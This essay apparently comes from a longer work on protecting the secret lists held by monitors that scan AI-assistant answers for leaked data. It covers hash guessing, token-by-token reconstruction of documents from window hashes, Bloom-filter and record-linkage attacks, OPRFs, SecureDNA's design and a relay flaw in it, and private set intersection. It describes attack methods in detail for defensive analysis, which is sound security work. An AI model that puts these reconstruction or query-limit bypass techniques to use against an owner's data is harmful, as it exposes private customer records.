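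As in a login, the developer has only one string to hash for each question and knows which salt to use. But an attacker can also tell from the question what sort of answer to try. Bricman therefore asks for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous", such as a chemical's standard name or its structure in a standard notation. A reasonable objection is that few important questions have such answers. If several wordings are correct, the hash won't match most of them, and if only a few answers are plausible, the attacker can try them all.

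Language models make guessing more effective because they can rank candidates by likelihood, which Bricman calls "likelihood prioritization". A model may rarely give the right answer on its first attempt but include it somewhere in a hundred attempts, and an attacker can hash all hundred in less than two hours. Models can produce good lists of guesses for secrets such as a diagnosis or the name of a company that the insurer might buy, but they are less useful for passwords. Hive Systems cites a study in which they guessed fewer than 1.5% of passwords correctly, far below conventional cracking software. Lists of common passwords already work well, and Hive Systems used one to recover the bcrypt-protected password "password" in about three seconds.

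Bricman concedes that salting and slow hashing are the protocol's only defences against guessing, but replies that the hashes only need to make an attack require enough computation to be unattractive. He also argues that a model able to narrow the answer to a hundred candidates already contains some of the knowledge. That second reply is fair for a benchmark, which measures how much knowledge a model contains, but it doesn't help the insurer's customer. If a model ranked epilepsy third among the likely reasons why a driver's claim went to medical review, a matching hash would confirm that epilepsy was the reason.

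The questions can also be dangerous, because they show which topics experts consider worth hiding. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and still get all of the important ones wrong.

Bricman also considers revealing only the total number of correct answers. An attacker could defeat this by changing one answer and checking whether the total falls. The same trick would work against a monitor's overall score if the thief could compute it at will.

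More recent benchmark designs limit what the published answers reveal, instead of making them require more computation to guess. *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes questions with several correct answers, of which the benchmark publishes one at random. For example, a question could ask for the result of a calculation plus either one or two. A model that calculates the result correctly will match the published answer about half the time, so a score well above 50% suggests that the model had access to the answer key. An earlier workshop paper, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, presents the same idea as an alternative to trusting one organisation with a private test. The method doesn't suit the insurer's monitor because it relies on the benchmark's designer choosing the questions, while the monitor has to recognise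 customers' real ID numbers, which the insurer can't choose.

### Rebuilding a document from its windows

Because the monitor stores hashes of overlapping windows of text, a thief can guess a long document one token at a time. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one at most 15.6 bits of entropy. A window of 20 random tokens would have 312 bits, far too many for any thief to guess all at once.

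Suppose the thief knows the first 19 tokens of a claim file because every file at the insurer opens with the same standard paragraph. The first stored hash covers a window of these 19 tokens and the next one. The thief appends each of the 50,000 possible tokens in turn, hashes the result and looks for that hash in the stolen data. The match reveals token 20. Tokens 2 to 20 are the first 19 tokens of the next window, so the thief can repeat the procedure to find token 21.

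For a document of n tokens, windows of w tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the whole reconstruction takes at most

V × (n − w + 1)

tests. With 500 tokens, that is 50,000 × 481, or about 2.4 × 10^7. At 10^10 hashes a second, the thief has the document in about 2.4 milliseconds. If the owner had stored only one hash of the whole document, the thief would have had to guess all 481 unknown tokens together.

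The known passage can be anywhere in the document, because the thief can work backwards in the same way. A slow hash gives limited protection. At one hash a minute, 2.4 × 10^7 tests would take 46 years on one core. But if a language model always ranked the right token among its ten most likely continuations, the thief would need at most 4,810 tests, which would take a little over three days.

A thief can undo the hashes of shorter windows without starting from a known passage. There are 27^8, or about 2.8 × 10^11, ways to fill one of Shu and Yao's eight-character windows with lower-case letters and spaces, and a thief can hash them all in 28 seconds. The recovered windows overlap by seven characters, so the thief can piece most of the text together. This works even if the owner replaces the Rabin fingerprints with SHA-256.

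The owner can make reconstruction much harder by storing fewer windows. Suppose the owner cuts the document into separate blocks of 20 tokens and hashes only those. The monitor still hashes every 20-token window of the answer, so it detects any verbatim passage of at least 39 tokens, because such a passage must contain a complete block. The thief has to guess 20 new tokens at once. If a good language model leaves about three bits of uncertainty in each token, a block has about 60 bits. Testing the roughly 10^18 plausible candidates would then cost several thousand dollars in hashing alone, and generating them with a language model would cost far more.

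Standard forms are easier to guess, because most of a block may be predictable and the rest may be a name or a date. Keeping a random tenth of the windows, as Shu and Yao tried, also helps less, because the thief then has to guess about ten tokens at a time on average. Those tokens have 30 bits of uncertainty, so once the thief has the candidates, hashing them takes a tenth of a second.

### What a Bloom filter hides

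A Bloom filter makes reconstruction less certain because some wrong tokens also match. If the thief tests v possible next tokens and the filter's false-positive rate is q, about v × q wrong tokens match at each step. With all 50,000 tokens and a rate of 0.10%, the thief finds about 50 wrong continuations. Each leads to about 50 more at the next step, so after three steps there are about 125,000 false paths.

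The thief can stop this growth by making v × q less than 1, so that false paths die out faster than they multiply. One way is to test only the 500 next tokens that a language model ranks as most plausible, which reduces wrong matches to about one every two steps. The model also rejects false paths that read fluently at first but stop making sense a few words later. If the right token is not among the 500, the path ends and the thief can go back and test more. A filter with 30 hash functions gives only about one false positive in a billion, so it hides almost nothing even from a thief without a language model.

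A much noisier filter could protect a long document and still be useful to the monitor. At a false-positive rate of 25%, each match gives the thief two bits of information, less than the three bits of uncertainty assumed for each token. Many plausible false documents will therefore pass every test, and their number grows with the length of the text. The monitor can wait for 20 matches in a row before it blocks an answer. The probability that 20 consecutive windows match by accident is 0.25^20, or about 10^−12, while a verbatim passage of 39 tokens always produces 20 matches. These figures assume that accidental matches are independent and that the text is equally unpredictable throughout. In real claim files, some parts are more predictable than others.

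The noise also doesn't protect a short secret inside a known text. If the thief knows everything around a customer's nine-digit ID number, at least 20 windows contain some part of the number, and together they form one test with the same false-positive rate of 10^−12. On average, only 0.001 wrong candidates out of a billion would pass.

### Attacks on Bloom filters in record linkage

The best-known published attacks on Bloom filters concern record linkage, in which hospitals or research institutes find the records they have in common without exchanging patients' names. In a method that Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher proposed in 2009, each hospital splits a name into pairs of letters and adds the pairs to a Bloom filter made for that name alone. The filters for "Smith" and "Smyth" share many bits, so a third party can match the records despite the different spelling. The third party can't simply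 test guesses, because the hospitals use keyed hash functions and don't give it the key.

Kuzu and colleagues showed in *A Constraint Satisfaction Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filters in Private Record Linkage* (2011) that an attacker can instead use how often each filter occurs. The same name always produces the same filter, so the most frequent filters probably belong to the most common names. The researchers used public voter records to show that the attack was feasible, but they also found settings that made the filters relatively resistant to it.

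Christen and colleagues published a stronger attack in *Efficient Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filters for Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2017). It pairs common filters with common names, then works out which letter pairs could have set each bit. For instance, if the filter for "Smith" has a 0 in some position, none of the letter pairs in "Smith" can map to that position. After enough eliminations, the attacker can start to work out the names behind other filters. The attack doesn't require knowing the hash functions or their settings, takes seconds, and succeeded against several of the defences proposed by then.

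A monitor that puts all its customers' data into one filter doesn't reveal these frequencies. The insurer might prefer a separate filter for each customer, so that an alert shows whose record has leaked. A thief could then count how often each pattern occurs, even if the hashing key were on another machine.

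## Does it help to keep a key on another machine?

To test guesses against a stolen table, a thief must compute the same hash as the owner. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can compute the hash of even a known ID number. Suppose the insurer picks a random 256-bit key and hashes its million ID numbers with it. The thief can still list all billion possible numbers, but to test any of them they would also have to guess which of 2^256 possible keys the insurer used.

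Hashing the text that the monitor reads requires the key. If the key is in the monitor's memory or settings, a thief who copies everything gets the key along with the table and can test all billion ID numbers in 0.1 seconds, just as with a salt. The owner therefore has to keep the key on other equipment, either a separate service with its own administrators or a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device that calculates with a key but does not release it. The monitor sends each window to this key server, receives the keyed hash and looks it up in its own table.

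A thief who copies the monitor's data and leaves can no longer test guesses. An attacker who takes control of the monitor and stays can still send guesses to the key server, as the monitor would, but the owner can limit this online guessing. Unlike with ordinary hashes, the owner can also recover from a theft by choosing a new key, rehashing the secrets and destroying the old key. After that, nobody can test new guesses against the stolen table.

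A keyed hash doesn't hide how often each value occurs, so the frequency attacks used against record linkage still work unless the owner stores each distinct value only once.

### Hiding the text from the key server

The key server in this arrangement receives every window of every answer, including any secrets the model leaks. That may be acceptable if the insurer runs the key server itself, but not if another company does. Sending an ordinary hash of each window wouldn't help much, because the key server's operator could recover short windows by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

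An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) is a protocol that lets the server apply its key to a window without seeing it. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, describe what is arguably the most popular version, by Naor, Pinkas and Reingold. It uses a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, in which raising an element to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is infeasible. The number of elements in the group is a large prime, p. A public hash function H turns a window q into an element X = H(q), and the keyed hash is X^K, where K is the secret key. The monitor obtains it in three steps:

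1. To blind the window, the monitor picks a random number r and sends the server L = X^r.
2. To evaluate it, the server raises L to the power K and returns L^K, which equals X^(rK).
3. To unblind the reply, the monitor raises it to the power s, where s is the number for which r × s leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. This cancels r and leaves X^K.

The squares modulo 23 form a group of 11 elements, which is far too small to be secure but large enough to illustrate the arithmetic. If X is 3 and K is 4, the keyed hash is 3^4 = 81, which is 12 modulo 23. The monitor picks r = 5 and sends 3^5, which is 13 modulo 23. The server returns 13^4, which is 18. Since 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the monitor computes 18^9 and gets 12, the keyed hash.

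Because r is random, L is equally likely to be any element of the group except 1, whatever the window contains. The server's operator therefore can't learn anything about the window from L, even with unlimited computing power. The monitor gets the keyed hash but can't feasibly work out K from it. OPRFs are also used in private set intersection, in which two parties find the items their lists share.

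### Splitting the key among several servers

An attacker who steals both the table and the key can go back to guessing secrets offline. The owner can make this harder by splitting the key K among several servers with Shamir secret sharing. The owner chooses a random polynomial f of degree t whose value at zero is K, and gives server number i the value f(i). Any t + 1 shares determine f and therefore K, but t shares leave every possible key equally likely.

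The monitor can use a key split among several servers without ever putting it back together. In the small example, the owner could choose f(x) = 4 + 2x, modulo 11, and give three servers the shares 6, 8 and 10. Any two shares are enough to recover the key. For servers 1 and 2, the rule is K = 2f(1) − f(2) = 12 − 8 = 4. The monitor sends both servers the blinded value 13, and they return 13^6 = 6 and 13^8 = 2. It applies the same rule in the exponent and gets 6^2 / 2 = 18, the same reply the single server gave.

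A dishonest key server could make the monitor miss a leaked secret by returning a wrong number, because the resulting keyed hash would almost certainly match nothing in the table. Baum and colleagues prevent this with one extra query per batch. The monitor chooses this query so that the product of all the inputs in the batch is a value whose keyed hash it already knows. If the unblinded replies don't multiply to that hash, at least one server gave a wrong answer, and the monitor can work out which. To escape detection, a server would have to make its errors cancel out, which the random blinding makes infeasible under the researchers' assumptions.

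The check adds almost no time. With five servers on a fast network, Baum and colleagues processed 5,000 inputs in 337 milliseconds without it and 339 milliseconds with it, using one processor core per machine. A 2,000-character answer has about 500 windows if the monitor starts a new one at every token, so the calculations for one answer would take about 34 milliseconds, plus the network delay. A vendor that monitors several companies might check a million such answers a day. At the measured speed, one client core and the five servers could check them in less than ten hours.

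### SecureDNA

The most developed system of this kind is SecureDNA, which its foundation launched in late 2022 to check DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order, called synthesizers, want to refuse requests for parts of dangerous viruses. If they published everything they refuse, a malicious customer could learn which new threats worry experts. Customers also want to keep their own designs confidential. SecureDNA therefore compares orders with a hazard list while trying to keep both secret.

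*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureDNA divides the information among several parties.

| Party | What it holds | What a thief gets from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | The hazard list in plain form | The whole list |
| Key servers | One share of the key each | Nothing about the list |
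| Hashed database | The keyed hashes of the list | Hashes that the thief can't test without the key servers |
| Synthesizer | Customers' orders and its own credentials | The orders, and a way to submit guesses |

When an order arrives, the synthesizer blinds its sequences and sends them to several key servers. It combines and unblinds their replies, then sends the resulting keyed hashes to the database, which reports whether any are on the list. The synthesizer then accepts or refuses the order. A biosafety officer can also give a laboratory a token that lets it order particular listed sequences for legitimate research.

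The synthesizer does the same job as the insurer's monitor but doesn't hold the table, so an attacker who breaks into it has to send every guess to both the database and the key servers. This gives two separate operators a chance to notice.

SecureDNA looks for exact matches, so a customer could try to avoid detection by changing a sequence slightly. The curator therefore lists predicted mutants too, so that exact hashes can also catch approximate matches. According to MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA*, the designers choose fragments at random from critical regions of a hazard and use software to rank the variants that would probably still work. They add a random number of these to the list, after removing any that also occur in harmless sequences in GenBank, a public database. There are too many working mutants to list them all, so SecureDNA periodically picks a new selection and rehashes the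 database. This "re-spinning", as the team calls it, outdates anything an attacker has learned about the listed mutants, although the original hazards remain on the list.

### Why SecureDNA also limits queries

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Companies and Available Tools to Assist Providers and Manufacturers* gives SecureDNA's minimum match as 30 base pairs. DNA has four bases, so a sequence of that length carries at most 60 bits of entropy. If the database held ordinary hashes, a thief could test all 2^60 possible sequences for about $6,000 at the graphics card prices used above.

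Most real searches would be much shorter. In May 2019, a reference database of viruses contained fewer than a billion distinct 42-base sequences, according to an early SecureDNA project page. An attacker who only wanted to know which known viruses were on the list would have fewer candidates to test than there are nine-digit ID numbers.

The key servers force attackers to submit guesses one by one, and the system limits how many each synthesizer can submit. The early project page argued that this would stop anyone from extracting the list, because the number of possible sequences was more than nine orders of magnitude larger than the number of queries expected worldwide in a year. That ratio fits 42-base windows, of which there are about 2 × 10^25, compared with an expected 10^15 bases of DNA a year. With 30-base windows the ratio falls to about 1,150, which still rules out an exhaustive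 search but by a much smaller margin. Neither window length protects sequences that an attacker can find in a public database. For those, the designers proposed adding decoys, plausible entries that pose no real threat, so that an attacker would learn less from a match.

### How an attacker could get round the limit

Sherman and colleagues analysed version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA and presented their results in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They had to work out some of the protocols from the source code because the written descriptions left out too much. They then used CPSA, a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network.

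They didn't break the OPRF. The flaw was in how a synthesizer proved its identity. Its encrypted connection already confirmed that it had reached a genuine server. SecureDNA added a protocol of its own to confirm the synthesizer's identity to the server, but CPSA found that this second check did not work. An attacker who controlled one key server could exploit the flaw as follows:

1. An honest synthesizer connects to the corrupt key server and presents its token, a certificate that includes its query limit.
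2. The attacker connects to an honest server and presents the same token.
3. The honest server sends a random challenge, and the attacker passes it on to the synthesizer.
4. The synthesizer signs the challenge, as it would in any normal connection.
5. The attacker forwards the signature, and the honest server accepts the attacker as the synthesizer.

The attacker could then use up the synthesizer's query allowance and do the same to other synthesizers. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration. They compare the flaw to one in the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol that went unnoticed for 17 years until Gavin Lowe found it with a similar tool.

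The attack worked because the synthesizer's signature did not cover the identity of the server it was connected to, so a signature meant for the corrupt server was also valid at an honest one. The researchers' fix adds the server's token and the session's identifier to the signed data. CPSA confirmed that both sides then authenticate each other, and SecureDNA adopted the fix in version 1.1.0, changing about five lines of code.

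Sherman and colleagues rate the risk as low. The attacker would first have to corrupt a server or tamper with the certificates that synthesizers trust, and a corrupt server could do simpler damage, such as returning wrong answers. But the OPRF that Baum and colleagues designed for SecureDNA is supposed to remain secure when a minority of key servers are malicious. In the deployed system, one malicious server could weaken the query limit, even though the mathematics protecting the key was sound.

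The limit was also weak because each synthesizer issued its own tokens, set the limit written in them, and could create any number of them. The SecureDNA team told the researchers that its servers now enforce their own limits. The team also generated the whole key in one place before splitting it, so a thief could have stolen all of it before the split. The team says a future update will change this.

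### The SecureDNA team's reply

The team answered that query limits were never its main defence. It relies on unpublished monitoring software and on staff who respond to alerts and can revoke a synthesizer's credentials. It said this monitoring would detect the unusual traffic and identify the offending server. Sherman and colleagues accept that this gives significant protection, but they couldn't examine the software. They argue that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, so the protocol itself should prevent attacks where possible.

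The team also said that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered hazards and the choice of mutants. This is a change of emphasis. In an early design summary, Secure DNA wanted the list's secrecy protected "at the highest possible level while preserving usability". Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the team now cares most about the privacy of customers' orders, because synthesizers won't adopt the system without it. Sherman and colleagues still consider the list's secrecy important, and point out that a much simpler design would do if it weren't.

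The reply is reasonable for a list of mostly published virus genomes. It would not reassure the insurer, because all of its entries are private and it can't replace a customer's ID number the way SecureDNA replaces its selection of mutants. The insurer could copy the monitoring, but someone would have to watch the alerts for as long as the system runs.

A large quantum computer would also defeat this kind of OPRF, because it could work out the key from an input and its keyed hash. A thief could copy the table today and attack it once such a computer exists, so the threat matters mainly for secrets that never expire, such as dates of birth. The SecureDNA team doubts that any quantum-resistant replacement would be fast and compact enough. *A Maliciously-Secure Post-Quantum OPRF from Crypto Dark Matter* (Aranha, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quantum-resistant OPRF that also protects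 against dishonest participants.

### Why query limits suit logins better than text

A person logs in a few times a day and usually types the right password, so the service can treat ten wrong attempts in a row as suspicious and lock the account. If the secret is a random four-digit PIN, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of guessing it in ten attempts.

A monitor's normal traffic looks like an attack on a login, because nearly every window it looks up is harmless text that matches nothing. A long run of failed lookups is therefore no reason for suspicion. The owner also can't set the limit below the number of lookups the monitor needs, which is 5 × 10^8 a day for the vendor that checks a million answers a day with 500 windows each. An attacker who hijacked that monitor and used its full allowance could test all one billion nine-digit numbers in two days.

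The owner can set a much lower limit on lookups if the monitor looks up only strings in the right format. If one answer in a hundred contains a nine-digit string, the monitor needs 10,000 lookups a day, and an attacker held to that rate would take about 270 years to try every nine-digit number. ID numbers need their own key, with its own limit. An OPRF server can't read the inputs it hashes, so if ID numbers and documents shared a key, an attacker could test ID numbers using the larger limit for documents.

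An attacker doesn't need to finish the search to find real ID numbers, though. About one in a thousand possible numbers belongs to a customer, so 10,000 guesses a day reveal about ten real ones. An attacker who already knows the last four digits of one customer's number can test the remaining 100,000 possibilities in ten days. About 100 of them will match other customers, so the attacker still needs a way to pick out the right one.

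The chance of noticing a hijacker also depends on who can see the matches. If the monitor holds the table, a hijacker can privately check the keyed hashes against it, and the key server's operator sees only the number of requests. If the table is on a third machine, as in SecureDNA, that machine's operator can count the matches too. The operator should notice the half a million matches a day that the two-day search would produce, but ten a day could easily pass for ordinary leaks and false alarms.

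Documents are harder to protect with a limit on lookups, because any part of an answer could come from one, so the monitor has to look up every window. If the table covers every overlapping window of a 500-token claim file, a hijacker can rebuild the file token by token, as described earlier. With a good language model, this could take fewer than 5,000 lookups, the number the monitor makes for ten ordinary answers.

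Storing only separate 20-token blocks makes the lookup limit useful again. At 5 × 10^8 lookups a day, testing the roughly 10^18 plausible versions of one block would take more than five million years. Blocks from a standard form could still be guessed quickly.

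## Can the monitor and the owner compare data without showing it to each other?

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the items that their lists share without showing each other the rest. The owner keeps the list of secrets, the monitor keeps the windows of the model's answer, and each sees the other's data only in blinded form. In 2015, Liu and colleagues worried that such protocols needed too much computation for time-sensitive work such as leak detection. The amount of computation is no longer a good reason to avoid PSI for exact matches, but it still is for approximate ones.

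### Three items on each side

A simple kind of PSI uses the same arithmetic as the OPRF in the previous section. Each party hashes its items to group elements and chooses a secret exponent. Raising an element to both exponents gives the same result in either order, so the parties can compare items that both have blinded.

Suppose the insurer's list has three ID numbers and the monitor has found three nine-digit strings in an answer. In the toy group of squares modulo 23, the insurer's numbers hash to 2, 3 and 13, and the monitor's strings hash to 3, 4 and 18.

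1. The owner raises its values to its secret power, 3, and sends the results: 8, 4 and 12.
2. The monitor raises its values to its own secret power, 2, and sends 9, 16 and 2.
3. The owner raises the monitor's three values to the power 3 and returns 16, 2 and 8, in the same order.
4. The monitor raises the owner's three values to the power 2 and gets 18, 16 and 6.

The number 16 is in both final lists and came first in the owner's reply, so the monitor's first string is a protected ID number. In a group of realistic size, the monitor learns nothing beyond this match except that the owner has two other items, and the owner learns only how many strings the monitor checked.

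The blinded list that the monitor receives in step 1 is a table of keyed hashes, with the owner's exponent as the key. The owner could choose a new exponent for every run, but would have to blind the whole list again each time. Blinding a million ID numbers would take over a minute at roughly the 15,000 values a second that Baum and colleagues measured for their OPRF, which is fine once a night but too slow to repeat for every answer.

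The parties can also choose who learns the result. If the monitor returns the owner's values with both exponents applied, the owner can make the comparison instead. The owner then learns which customer's number leaked, and an outside vendor running the monitor doesn't learn which string was sensitive. But the owner has to tell the monitor to block the answer, and if the answer contains only one ID number, the vendor can tell from that instruction that the number is sensitive.

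### Revealing only a count, or only a verdict

In step 3, the owner could shuffle the three values before returning them. The monitor would still see that one of its strings matched, but not which one. This suits long documents, where the number of matching windows matters more than which ones match. Shuffling hides little if the monitor can repeat the check with one window removed and see whether the count falls, as an attacker could with Bricman's benchmark scores.

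A threshold version also hides the count. For each window, the two parties run a protocol that gives each of them a random-looking number. The two numbers add up to 1 if the window is on the owner's list and 0 if it isn't, but neither number reveals anything by itself. Each party adds up its own numbers, and the two then run a second protocol that reveals only whether the combined total reaches the threshold.

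In the earlier example, the assistant repeated four of the seven windows in a sentence about a claimant's seizures. With a threshold of three, the monitor would detect that the answer contained a leak. If the answer had repeated only one stock phrase, the monitor couldn't detect that the phrase was on the list. This extra protection requires more computation and more messages for every window, including the harmless ones.

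### A very large list and a small query

In this protocol, the owner has to send its entire list. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) uses 29 bytes for each blinded item. At that size, the insurer's million ID numbers would take up 29 megabytes, which the monitor could download once and reuse.

Services that check for stolen passwords have much longer lists. People often reuse passwords, so criminals try stolen ones on other websites. The services collect stolen passwords and let people check whether theirs is among them. A billion blinded records would need 29 gigabytes, and Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* that existing PSI protocols couldn't handle lists of that size. The services therefore divide the list into buckets and compare the user's password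 with only one.

Have I Been Pwned, the best-known of these services, assigns each password to a bucket by the first five characters of its SHA-1 hash. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16^5, or 1,048,576, buckets. Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, gives the example of the password "P@ssw0rd", whose hash begins 21BD1. The user's software sends only those five characters. The service returns the rest of every hash in the bucket, 788 of them in this case, and the software looks for the rest of the password's hash among them. It finds a match, with a count showing that the password has appeared 83,129 times in breaches.

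Hunt, who runs the service, chose five characters as a compromise. With four, each reply would be 16 times larger, and with six, each password would be hidden among fewer others. The design takes few resources to run because the service can cache replies. Have I Been Pwned's *Pwned Passwords* reports more than 18 billion requests a month, with over 99.9% answered from a cache. The size of the replies turned out to leak information. Cloudflare's *Pwned Passwords Padding (ft. Lava Lamps and Workers)* explains that buckets differ in length, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could identify the bucket from the length of the reply. Padding the replies hides their true length.

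The method protects the user's password but not the service's list, because anyone can download a bucket and guess the passwords behind its hashes. Hunt accepts this because the stolen passwords are already public, but the insurer couldn't do the same with its customers' ID numbers.

### What a hash prefix leaks

Li and colleagues tested how much the five-character prefix would help a dishonest or hacked service that also knew the user's name and tried to log in to their account elsewhere. For users with no earlier password in a known breach, the attacker guessed 71% of passwords within 1,000 attempts, 12 times as many as without the prefix. For users with an earlier breached password, the prefix raised the success rate from 56% to 83%.

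The prefix helps an attacker, who can work down a list of popular passwords and skip every one whose hash begins differently. With a million buckets, one guess can be as effective as up to a million guesses made without the prefix. Li and colleagues call their scenario conservative because the service can't always tell whose password it is checking.

They compared four ways of choosing the bucket. The last column compares the attacker's success in 1,000 guesses with and without the bucket's identifier.

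| What determines the bucket | Data per check | Time per check | Increase in attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password (Have I Been Pwned) | 32 KB | 0.22 s | 12 times |
| Password, with popular ones copied into many buckets | 558 KB | 0.53 s | 2 times |
| Username and password together (Google's first version) | 1,066 KB | 0.49 s | 10 times |
| Username only | 1,066 KB | 0.52 s | None |

Using only the username works best for passwords, but a monitor reading free text has no record of which customer a string belongs to. Copying common entries into more buckets wouldn't help with ID numbers, because no ID number is more common than another.

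A similar search for e-mail addresses uses six characters of the hash. The service holds about five billion addresses, so each prefix fits about 300 of them. Hunt defends the search by pointing out that 16^34 possible hashes share any given prefix, but an attacker only has to consider addresses that exist. The insurer's ID numbers would be even easier to identify. A five-character prefix fits about 950 of the billion possible numbers, and someone who had the customer list and knew that the number was real could narrow these to about two on average. The insurer should therefore avoid buckets and let the monitor download the whole blinded list.

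### Google's Password Checkup

Google's Password Checkup protects the service's list as well, by running PSI inside the bucket. The user's browser hashes the username and password together, using a deliberately slow function called Argon2, and blinds the result. It sends the blinded hash to Google with a two-byte prefix of the original hash. Google's server applies its own exponent to the blinded hash and returns the result with the blinded contents of the bucket. The browser then removes its blinding and looks for the result in the bucket. It never sees the other passwords in a form that would let it test guesses without the server.

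Thomas and colleagues released the system as a browser extension in February 2019. In its first month, nearly 670,000 people installed it and it checked 21 million logins, of which 1.5% used a stolen username and password. The typical check took 8.5 seconds, and one in ten took more than 18. About half of the time was spent computing the slow hash, and most of the rest was spent downloading the bucket. Users could keep browsing while they waited. The team planned to switch to choosing buckets by username alone, which would require a second slow hash.

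Every 1,000 checks cost Google about $0.19, almost all of it for sending data. If a monitor checked each of the 500 windows in an answer separately, the checks would cost about $0.10 an answer, or $95,000 a month for a million answers a month. A monitor that had already downloaded the list would avoid nearly all of this cost.

### Catching similar passwords

Someone whose password "yhTgi456" has leaked may just add a 7 to the end, which an exact check would miss. *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) extended Google's approach to catch such changes. The service generates likely variants of each stolen password and adds them to the list with a marker, so it can reply "match", "similar" or "none". SecureDNA's list of predicted mutants uses the same idea.

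Pal and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows a user's stolen password and gets ten guesses at the user's current password. With an exact-match service, the attacker succeeded against 10.1% of accounts. With ten variants of each stolen password on the list, this fell to 2.8%, assuming everyone who got a warning chose a new password. Cloudflare deployed the system with eight variants per password. The system answered half of requests in under 135 milliseconds and 95% in under 573, and flagged about 20% more logins than exact matching alone.

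The variants also make it easier to extract the list. An attacker who queries a variant learns that the real password is close, which narrows the search. In 1,000 queries, a simulated attacker could learn 6.6% of the stored passwords from an exact-match service and 13.6% from one with ten variants. Removing the 10,000 most popular passwords and their variants cut this to 3.3%, but the insurer can't drop the customers whose numbers are easiest to guess.

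Listing variants of ID numbers would also cause false alarms. A nine-digit number has 81 variants with one digit changed. The variants for a million customers would cover about 8% of all nine-digit numbers, so the monitor would flag that share of harmless ones.

### Fuzzy PSI

Fuzzy PSI finds similar items without listing their variants. It treats each item as a point with several coordinates and reports pairs that are within a chosen distance of each other. It can match fingerprints or faces, where two scans of the same person are never quite identical. For text, the coordinates could come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

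If each party has 65,536 points, there are more than four billion pairs to compare. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these comparisons in two stages. The parties first compute an identifier for every point, and two close points from opposite sides always get the same one. They then check the distance only between points with equal identifiers. As in the threshold version of PSI, each party holds only a random-looking share of the result, and the party receiving the answer learns one of the other party's items only if that item is close enough to one of its own.

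This works only if each party's own points are well separated. Each point must have at least one coordinate where the range of values within the chosen distance doesn't overlap any other point's range. Suppose the distance is 16 and coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 255. At most eight points can have non-overlapping ranges in any one coordinate, so with 16 coordinates the list can hold at most 128 points. Finer coordinates allow more points, but they don't help with the insurer's claim files, which repeat the same standard paragraphs and so produce nearly identical points.

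Singh, Jia and Kate (2026) report in *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for Real-World Datasets* that real data doesn't satisfy the separation assumptions in earlier work. They propose assuming only that points are not too densely packed, and a way to convert existing protocols to use this weaker assumption.

Yang and colleagues' protocol is up to 145 times faster than one earlier protocol they tested, but it is still slow for live monitoring. When each side had 65,536 points with four to 16 coordinates, it took 17 to 56 seconds and sent 0.9 to 5.8 gigabytes. With 256 points each, it took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Both parties ran on one server with a simulated link of 10 gigabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, just sending 5.8 gigabytes would take nearly eight minutes. The protocol assumes that both parties follow its rules.

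Checking even one short answer against a long list requires sending a lot of data, because the amount depends on the combined size of the two sets. By extrapolation, comparing a single answer with a million points of four coordinates each would require sending about seven gigabytes. Embeddings usually have far more coordinates, and the amount of data rises in proportion. Pal and colleagues considered using a different protocol to compare 100-coordinate password embeddings and estimated that each query would take 16 seconds, excluding network delay.

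### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a service in which a user sends an encrypted prompt to a language model and gets an encrypted answer. The server can't read either one, so it can't check the text directly for attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. *HE-Guardrail* runs this check on the encrypted data instead.

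The check produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then computes

g × (model's answer) + (1 − g) × (refusal) + noise.

The user decrypts the result and sees either the answer or the refusal. The noise is needed because g is never exactly 0. Without it, if g were 0.01, a faint copy of the blocked answer would remain in the result, and the user could recover it.

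HE-Guardrail protects the user's text from the company running the model. It doesn't protect an owner's secrets from the monitor, because the server holds the guardrail unencrypted. Min and colleagues also leave out checks on finished answers, which a leak monitor would need. These checks can't start until the model has finished, so they would add to the already long wait.

The owner could instead encrypt the list, keep the key and let the monitor compare answers with the encrypted list. A thief who copied the list couldn't test any guesses, because the results would be encrypted too. But the monitor couldn't read the results either, so it would have to send each one to the owner for decryption. Matching on encrypted data can also be slow. Pal and colleagues timed two password-checking protocols in which the server calculates on an encrypted filter, and a single check took 46 seconds with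 one and 39 seconds with the other.

### What PSI does not prevent

PSI controls what the parties learn from the comparison, but not what they submit. As with an OPRF, someone who has taken over the monitor can submit guessed ID numbers instead of windows from an answer. Pal and colleagues had the same problem when they considered letting users' software generate the password variants. The server couldn't check that they were variants, so an attacker could submit unrelated guesses in their place. The owner therefore still needs the query limits described in the previous section.

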